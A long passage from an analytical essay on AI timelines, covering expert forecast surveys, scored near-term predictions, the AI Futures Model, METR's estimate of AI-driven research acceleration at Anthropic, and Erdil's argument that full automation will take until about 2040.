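P(AGI by t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by t, given AGI before 2100)

That makes the overall chance 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. This calculation is approximate, because the institute took each median separately across the experts, but it puts the panel's central date several years later than the one in the headline.

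Two features of the question, however, mean that capable AI could arrive well before the date given. First, the question requires agreement that a system qualifies, so a panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2035 and three years of argument about it should answer 2038. There has already been such a dispute, over whether Claude Opus 4.5 counted as AGI. Second, the definition includes the word "every", so a system that met the standard in all but one desk job would not be AGI, even if it had already automated most of AI research.

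The panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, about 20 years before it expected AI that most of its members would call AGI. This suggests that the experts expect most of the wait to come after AI has become a good software engineer. The breadth of other work, cost or the difficulty of getting people to agree would have to explain that delay.

LEAP also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance implied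 for AGI by 2039. Many of the experts must think AI can transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, so 2050 is a poor stand-in for when transformative AI will arrive.

The experts behind these averages disagreed widely here too. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the first report, notes that the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%.

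He also repeats a figure that the institute had to correct. The first report described several scenarios for 2030, and the institute at first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" one. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that the panelists had instead been asked what share of LEAP's panelists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* says the institute accepted the criticism and changed both the report and the post.

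The two readings can differ a great deal. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even though she sees no chance of a majority choosing it. Another might see a 25% chance of progress so fast that 80% of the panel would choose that scenario, and a 75% chance of slower progress, in which case only 4% would. He would also answer 23%, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. The figure therefore does not give the experts' probability of rapid progress. The AGI question also relies on the panel's opinion, but it avoids this problem because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree.

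### Nearer forecasts and their outcomes

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He was also checking his own predictions, as he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and had joined LEAP that August. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

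| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP medians, spring 2026: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
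| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
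| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large by now | Not large |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most other people's, so the typical panelist missed by more than the table suggests. The time horizon figures are for software tasks and come from the evaluation group METR. LEAP's panelists knew that the figure was 1.5 hours when their survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and roughly doubled the figure. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked on track in October. If he is right, the eight hours that the median expert expected by 2030 is less than half a doubling away.

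The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

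LEAP's experts had been more hopeful, though they were still thinking in terms of decades. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most hopeful quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and the least hopeful quarter gave 30%. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthroughs. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

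Todd gives some reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. He had misjudged how test scores grow, too. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 64% after two and a half years, but someone who expects it to gain two percentage points every six months would predict 12%.

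In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. The superforecasters' forecast for the cost of training runs was too low, and developers passed it a year early. Spending is an input to Cotra's model, so a forecaster who used the superforecasters' figure would have dated transformative AI too late even if everything else in the model had been right.

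Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. *AI 2027* described a very fast path. Its revenue forecast was too low, but events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario.

### What the misses imply for the long dates

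Forecasters who were very wrong about 2026 may still be right about 2050, depending on how closely the two forecasts are connected. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AGI comes soon and a 75% chance that it comes late, and AI then beats a test years early. If she had thought this four times as likely if AGI comes soon, Bayes' rule raises her probability of early AGI from 25% to 57%. If she had thought it only one and a half times as likely, because AI could easily master such tests and still be bad at most jobs, her probability rises to 33%.

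FrontierMath on its own is probably closer to the second case, because its problems have definite answers, unlike most office work. The solutions to open problems are stronger evidence. They count against one specific reason for expecting a long wait, which was that AI could pass examinations but not discover anything new. Anyone who based their date on that reason should move it much earlier. Forecasters who worried mainly about cost, reliability or the range of human jobs have learned less, although revenue figures show that customers' spending on AI is already growing faster than expected.

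The correct forecasts about GDP and employment don't support the later dates either, because Todd made the same predictions while arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. If both camps expected little economic change by 2026, seeing little change gives no reason to favor either.

It would be a mistake to correct the long-range forecasts simply by scaling up the errors in the nearer ones. Todd had expected AI to need four or five years to get nearly full marks on FrontierMath, and it needed about one. Applying the same ratio to LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI would move the date from 2050 to about 2032, but the ratio comes from a single test, and the revenue forecast would give a much smaller correction. Company leaders have a better record, but their predictions can also run late. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they say will happen in six months happens in six to 18. In 2025, by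 Wladawsky-Berger's account, they were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If forecasts several years out also took up to three times as long, the latest of those dates could slip to 2037.

The LEAP panelists changed their forecasts only a little. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question about AI's importance in 2040 twice. On the ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, to "technology of the century".

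About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. In a period when AI was beating most forecasts, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of that movement is probably noise. A small average change is defensible on this question, since AI's importance in 2040 depends on how widely people use it, and use had grown only slightly faster than forecasters expected. A small change would be harder to defend for a date that depends on capability alone. The superforecasters, whom Todd found among the slowest in his scoring, revised their answers about twice as much as the experts and now expect AGI three years earlier. Both groups answered by May, at least four months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution.

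## The case for automated AI research before 2030

The LEAP experts expected most of the wait for AGI to come after AI had become a good software engineer, but forecasters with short timelines think that part of the wait will be brief. They think AI that writes software well will speed up AI research, and the faster research will soon produce AI that can do the research by itself. That AI would then quickly master the rest of human cognitive work. The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts around this feedback, which Cotra's 2020 model left out.

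### From coding to research to other work

The group's first milestone is the automated coder. Once it exists, researchers no longer have to wait for anyone to program their experiments, but people still choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. The forecasters call this skill research taste. An AI with enough research taste to be worth more to a company than the best human researchers is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). SARs then do the research that leads to TED-AI, and then to superintelligence.

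Better AI makes research faster, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Suppose, for illustration, that SAR is four years away at the 2024 pace. If the pace doubles and stays there, SAR arrives in two years. If the pace doubles and then rises by half after each year's worth of progress at the 2024 pace, the four stages take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, a little over 14 months in all. If ideas instead become so hard to find that the doubled pace drops by a fifth after each stage, SAR arrives in nearly three years.

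Even the pessimistic version of this example ends before 2030, so someone who expects TED-AI in 2040 must reject more than the assumption that the speed-up compounds. If research stayed at double its old pace, the 13 years to 2040 would bring 26 years of progress at the old rate. Someone who expects TED-AI in 2040 must therefore think that the speed-up is much smaller than it looks or will not last, that automating research would still take decades of progress at the old rate, or that a SAR would take many years to become good at everything else.

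### How the AI Futures Model works

The group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model's main driver is effective compute, which grows when companies buy more chips, adding to the physical computation in a training run, and when they find better methods through research. That research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and AI adds to the labour.

The next step is to decide how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The original version relied on METR's time horizons. As Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August 2026, people disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less growth in effective compute than the last. This matters a great deal because, if each doubling takes a tenth less growth than the one before, reaching an infinite horizon takes only ten times as much growth as the next doubling.

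In August they added two other ways of setting the threshold. They favoured coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend to the level they expect of an automated coder. To use invented numbers, if AI made programmers three times as fast today, the remainder would be 2. If it doubled every five months and an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 33, that level would be four doublings, or 20 months, away. The other new method used revenue as a guide, since customers should pay more as AI takes over more paid work.

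The last step is feedback from AI to research. As effective compute approaches the threshold, AI does more of the coding, which speeds up research and so improves methods faster. After coding is fully automated, further growth in effective compute improves the AI's research taste until it becomes a SAR. The inputs are uncertain, so the forecasters give each a range and run the model with many combinations. The model's probability of a SAR by a given year is the share of runs that reach one by then.

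One of the most important inputs is how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. Outsiders had little data on this speedup until November 2026.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

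The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at the release of Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. The newer internal models make that reading hard to sustain.

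The estimate also depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, as Bot Mutiny reports. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, and nobody knows how closely they track performance on work without clear answers.

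METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

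Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so although it may well support the conclusion, readers cannot assume that it settles the matter.

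Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic acknowledged publicly that the speed-up from AI was large but less than double. Its central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

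The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing from the same week as METR's report, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on her reading of METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

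### From a doubled pace to a 1.7-fold acceleration

The AI Futures Project needed the part of the speed-up that AI had caused, because that is the part its model predicts. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7. Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost exactly this figure:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 from AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 from everything else

The two factors multiply to 2. Taking 80% of the extra speed directly would give 1.8, so the choice of method matters much less than the inputs. With the same 80% share, METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 imply accelerations of 1.2 and 2.4, while the 1.4 for all developers implies 1.3. The lowest of these estimates, 1.2, is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

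An acceleration of 1.7 in overall progress implies a far greater speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra explains why, starting from a doubled pace. Better methods are only one source of growth in effective compute. If they supply a share s of it and training compute grows as before, methods must improve g times as fast as they used to, where

(1 − s) + s × g = 2

g is 3 if methods supply half the growth and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

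Labour is only one input to better methods. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster discovery also uses up ideas sooner, so the required uplift in labour keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that the uplift needed today is tenfold. She compares this to putting every Anthropic researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

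Anthropic's staff reported a similar uplift, about 12-fold, but they did so through emoji reactions to informal Slack polls. Other evidence also points to a large speed-up, though one well below 12-fold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

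METR also ran a small randomised experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 presumably helped too, so the speed-up over working without AI would be larger. But an automatic timer can score this task, and researchers rarely get such clear feedback.

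The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he calculates that even a sevenfold uplift would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI. When OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By his calculation, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3. This figure understates the total benefit of AI because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and it comes from OpenAI rather than Anthropic, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 is far too wide for those differences alone to explain.

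Tadepalli also questions the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but companies run experiments on chips as well, and one whose researchers had become much more productive would want to give them more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's model, in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

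labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half. The AI-driven factor would then be about 1.36 instead of 1.74.

AI made the extra chips worth using, so one could reasonably credit AI with their effect too. But a forecaster extending the trend should still count the chips separately, because software can make researchers more productive year after year, while a company can move only so many chips from other work to experiments. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many it has moved. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

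### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecast dates. Lifland and colleagues calculated that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 was five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had run their model with each forecaster's assumptions. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, had produced less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

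They therefore tried several simpler ways of dating SAR alongside the full model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
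| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method gives July or September, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs. The fourth gives December if the self-reported uplifts are accurate. It gives July if AI had automated almost nothing a year earlier, because the recent growth would then be steeper.

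The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which should make their dates too late. The self-reports may be too optimistic, which would make the second date too early. The trend-based methods all depend largely on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five or six independent forecasts would be.

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback and because, in the runs that pass the filter, AI had usually matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. The forecasters also tried requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May. This made SAR arrive later because the runs that fit both figures were growing more slowly than most of those that fit the November figure alone.

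Filtering the model this way treats the 1.7 as a fact, although it comes from an uncertain estimate and a guess about causes. Suppose the model's 4% chance of such an acceleration was correct. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that METR would report the acceleration 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After METR's report, the probability that it was real would be only 25%. So anyone who is confident in the 1.7 must also think the model's earlier odds were badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues do think so, and they looked for the fault in both the model's inputs and its structure but could not reach a strong conclusion.

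Their overall forecasts were less extreme than the filtered model's. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on these forecasts. It bears much more directly on the SAR forecast than on the TED-AI forecast because, as Tadepalli objects, evidence about AI research cannot show how easily a SAR would master other fields.

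In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts most of the argument but not the headline claim. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

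*AI 2027* began as an attempt at prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, using trends, wargames and expert feedback, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. *Introducing AI 2027*, the April 2025 launch post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading it as a fast scenario, at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and his co-authors' medians were later, some in the early 2030s.

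His published medians since then refer to different milestones, so only some of the rows below are directly comparable.

| When he gave the forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
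| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | By the end of 2027 |

The forecasters' largest shift toward longer timelines came with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A major reason was that they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. METR's report estimates that speedup. If its estimate is right, the shift was a mistake, and the older model was closer on this point.

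The dates had started to move earlier well before METR's report. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland made a similar change. The group reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. In August it moved its dates slightly earlier again.

Critics disagree about the latest revision. Mowshowitz thinks it came late. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that AI was accelerating their work. In his view, most of the people who changed their minds in November should have listened earlier. Tadepalli thinks they have changed their minds too much, and too readily in one direction. He points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its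 competitors in public models during 2026 even though its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI labour were now decisive, a laboratory with weaker internal models should have found that very hard.

These forecasters lengthened their timelines by years and then reversed most of that change within eleven months, largely because of changing views about how much today's AI helps researchers. Forecasters should revise their dates when they learn something important, but these dates are only as reliable as the measurements of that help, and current estimates still range from 1.3-fold to 12-fold.

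## The case that full automation takes until about 2040

Ege Erdil accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but still expects full automation to take until about 2040. He thinks ordinary jobs need abilities that AI still lacks, and that each of these will take much more computation and data to develop. He also doubts that AI research on a fixed stock of chips could produce them. In 2025 he made this case with Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

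### What ordinary jobs require

Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. For example, computers could beat the world chess champion long before a robot could clear a table. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said that many of the milestones in AI since 1950 had been feats of complex reasoning. On this view, AI's success at mathematics was less surprising than it seemed, and was weak evidence of how well AI could do the other things people do.

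One of his examples was Claude's attempt to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could advise a player stuck in Mount Moon, a cave near the start, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself. Erdil thought AI was still very far from being able to pick up and play an unfamiliar game, which most people can do without much trouble.

Erdil also thought that people who expect quick automation underestimate how complicated jobs are. An AI that can book flights doesn't replace a travel agent, because booking is only a small part of the agent's day. Patel answered that the rest of what people do on a computer is made up of similar small tasks. Erdil replied that, by that reasoning, everything people do is just moving parts of the body, and the hard part is combining the movements.

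An AI's weakest ability can hold back all the others. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers why there might still be no superintelligence in 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its remaining weaknesses limit its usefulness. Users decide that AGI has arrived, but after a month or so the model starts to seem stupid. If AI did 90% of a researcher's work a hundred times faster but couldn't help with the other 10%, the whole job would go only about nine times faster.

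Beren Millidge, of the open-model developer Zyphra, described a future in which AI masters every task that people turn into a benchmark but still struggles with the rest. He thought this unlikely because models already apply some of what they learn in training to other tasks.

A missing ability can also delay full automation without delaying AI research. In the 2023 dialogue between Cotra and colleagues, neither Cotra nor Erdil expected AI to get much better within a few years at transfer learning, which means applying what it has learned in one area to another. Erdil saw this as a major reason to think AI would not speed up its own development very much. Cotra thought it probably could anyway, because developers could train it directly for AI research. The agents now at work in AI laboratories suggest she was right. Weak transfer learning may well explain why AI cannot yet do most jobs,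 but it is a poor reason to expect slow AI research.

### What each new ability costs

No existing trend directly gives a date for full automation. Erdil noted in 2025 that AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, and that extrapolating from this share would put full automation centuries away, which he didn't believe. He and Besiroglu instead counted the major abilities AI had gained and asked how much computation each had taken.

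Since AlexNet in 2012, the computation used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. Besiroglu counted roughly three big gains over the past decade, or about one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning well enough for coding and mathematics. He suggested that automating remote work might also require AI to stay coherent over very long tasks, to act independently, and to understand images and sound as well as text. At the same rate, these three abilities would take another nine orders of magnitude. He expected computation to grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power supplies and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

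Extrapolating from the same history by years instead of by computation gives a much earlier date. The gains came about three years apart, so three more would take nine years, ending by 2034. The later date is right only if computation produced the earlier gains and its growth soon slows.

The list of abilities is also fairly arbitrary. Patel pointed out that it had taken perhaps 1% more computation to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, that reasoning had taken similarly little, and that perhaps agency would too. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seemed to take so little only because developers had already built what it depended on. In 2015 they would have had to gather trillions of words of text and find ways to run large models quickly. Erdil added that AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for learning board games from scratch, had once looked like the basis of a general intelligence, until people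 tried to apply the approach to mathematics and other fields and got poor results.

Developments in AI agency increasingly favor Patel's view. Games are only one test of agency, but they are the test Erdil and Besiroglu chose. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could play an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam through to the end, and Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027. If the computation in the largest training runs keeps growing about 3.6-fold a year, it will rise roughly 25-fold between mid-2025 and then, which is less than one and a half orders of magnitude. If Erdil's prediction also comes true, AI will have gained this ability with less than half the increase in computation, measured in orders of magnitude, that his and Besiroglu's count implied.

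### Three dates in three years

Erdil's published medians refer to different events.

| When he gave the forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI can replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely | 40 years away, or about 2063 |
| 2025 | AI can do literally everything that can be done remotely | Around 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Erdil's forecast date has moved more than 20 years earlier, even though he is now forecasting a harder event. Full automation normally includes physical work, so his current median for remote work alone should be 2040 or earlier. In 2025, Besiroglu's dates were about five years earlier than Erdil's.

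Erdil doubted computation-based models in 2023 partly because he was generally wary of arguments with extraordinary conclusions. He also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for Hofstadter's law, which is that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that it is a mistake to apply the law when extending a trend, since nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for human optimism. Measured effective compute has so far grown faster than either Cotra or Davidson assumed, which supports Kokotajlo.

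Erdil's doubts about the models seem to have eased since the 2023 dialogue. At that time, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra's estimate of 2036 for remote work if he had fully trusted the models. A median of 2040 for full automation is about what one would expect if he now trusts them much more. All three participants said that a large improvement in transfer learning would shorten their timelines, and an AI that could beat any game on Steam would have to be good at transfer learning.

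The direction of a forecaster's past revisions is a weak guide to the next one. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his dates later and then earlier again. Still, a forecaster who has twice moved his date in the same direction may still need to move it further.

### Labour, chips and the software-only singularity

Erdil describes a software-only singularity as one in which a company's chips and data are roughly fixed, apart from the data its AI generates. The gains still multiply over many orders of magnitude before they taper off, so ten years of progress might take six months. In November 2026 he told Patel that this was perhaps 10 to 20% likely within three years, and that the evidence did not justify a higher figure.

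The central technical dispute is whether research output is limited mainly by labour or by the computation available for experiments. Tadepalli explains that research needs both, because researchers come up with the ideas and need chips to test them. Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, can be used to estimate how much research output would rise if researchers worked faster but had no additional compute.

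Take a company whose researchers become ten times as fast while its chips stay the same. Its methods improve 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. If better methods supply two-thirds of overall progress and larger training runs supply the rest at their old pace, overall progress speeds up by

1/3 + 2/3 × 3.5 ≈ 2.7

To make methods improve ten times as fast with the same chips, the researchers would have to be about 66 times as fast.

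In this formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. That may be too generous. A simple alternative with the same weights makes labour and chips harder to substitute:

rate = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ experiment compute)

Labour and compute both start at 1. If compute stays at 1, the rate cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, however many AI researchers the company runs. This second formula is an illustration, not anyone's estimate.

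| Speed of researchers, with chips unchanged | Rate of improvement, Greenblatt's formula | Rate of improvement, alternative formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 44.7 | 2.2 |

The two formulas give nearly the same answer when researchers are twice as fast, but differ by a factor of 20 when they are a thousand times as fast. Measurements of a modest speed-up can therefore hardly show which formula is closer to the truth. A forecast of a software-only singularity relies on the relationship between labour and chips at speeds that nobody has observed. This is a good reason for Erdil's caution, but it doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. Better research taste would help a company cope with a shortage of chips, because an AI that chose its experiments twice as well would need only half as many.

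Even if labour can always substitute for chips, runaway growth also requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by more than the next improvement becomes harder to find. If AI becomes efficient enough to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, research goes 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, it arrives in 11% less time and progress accelerates. But if it takes twice as much, the doubling arrives in 37% more time and progress slows down.

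The process would also end when methods could not be improved any further. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, told Patel that much depends on how far today's training recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

Some evidence suggests that chips already limit research. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. The report also says that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, but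 that the company had acquired much more computing power too, so one cannot credit the increase to AI labour alone.

The public record suggests that AI labour was still contributing little to some kinds of research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared the history of efficiency records in seven problems, including training a small language model, compressing text and playing chess. AI had contributed to the records in two of them, but none of the seven showed a clear change of pace like those METR found in mathematics and in the discovery of security flaws. Experiments with a small language model need little compute, so a shortage of chips doesn't easily explain the lack of a clear change there. However, AI companies may well have had better tools in private, and results from August are already old.

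### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

The most detailed public figures on AI doing AI research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish, without human help, the work researchers give them.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
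|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

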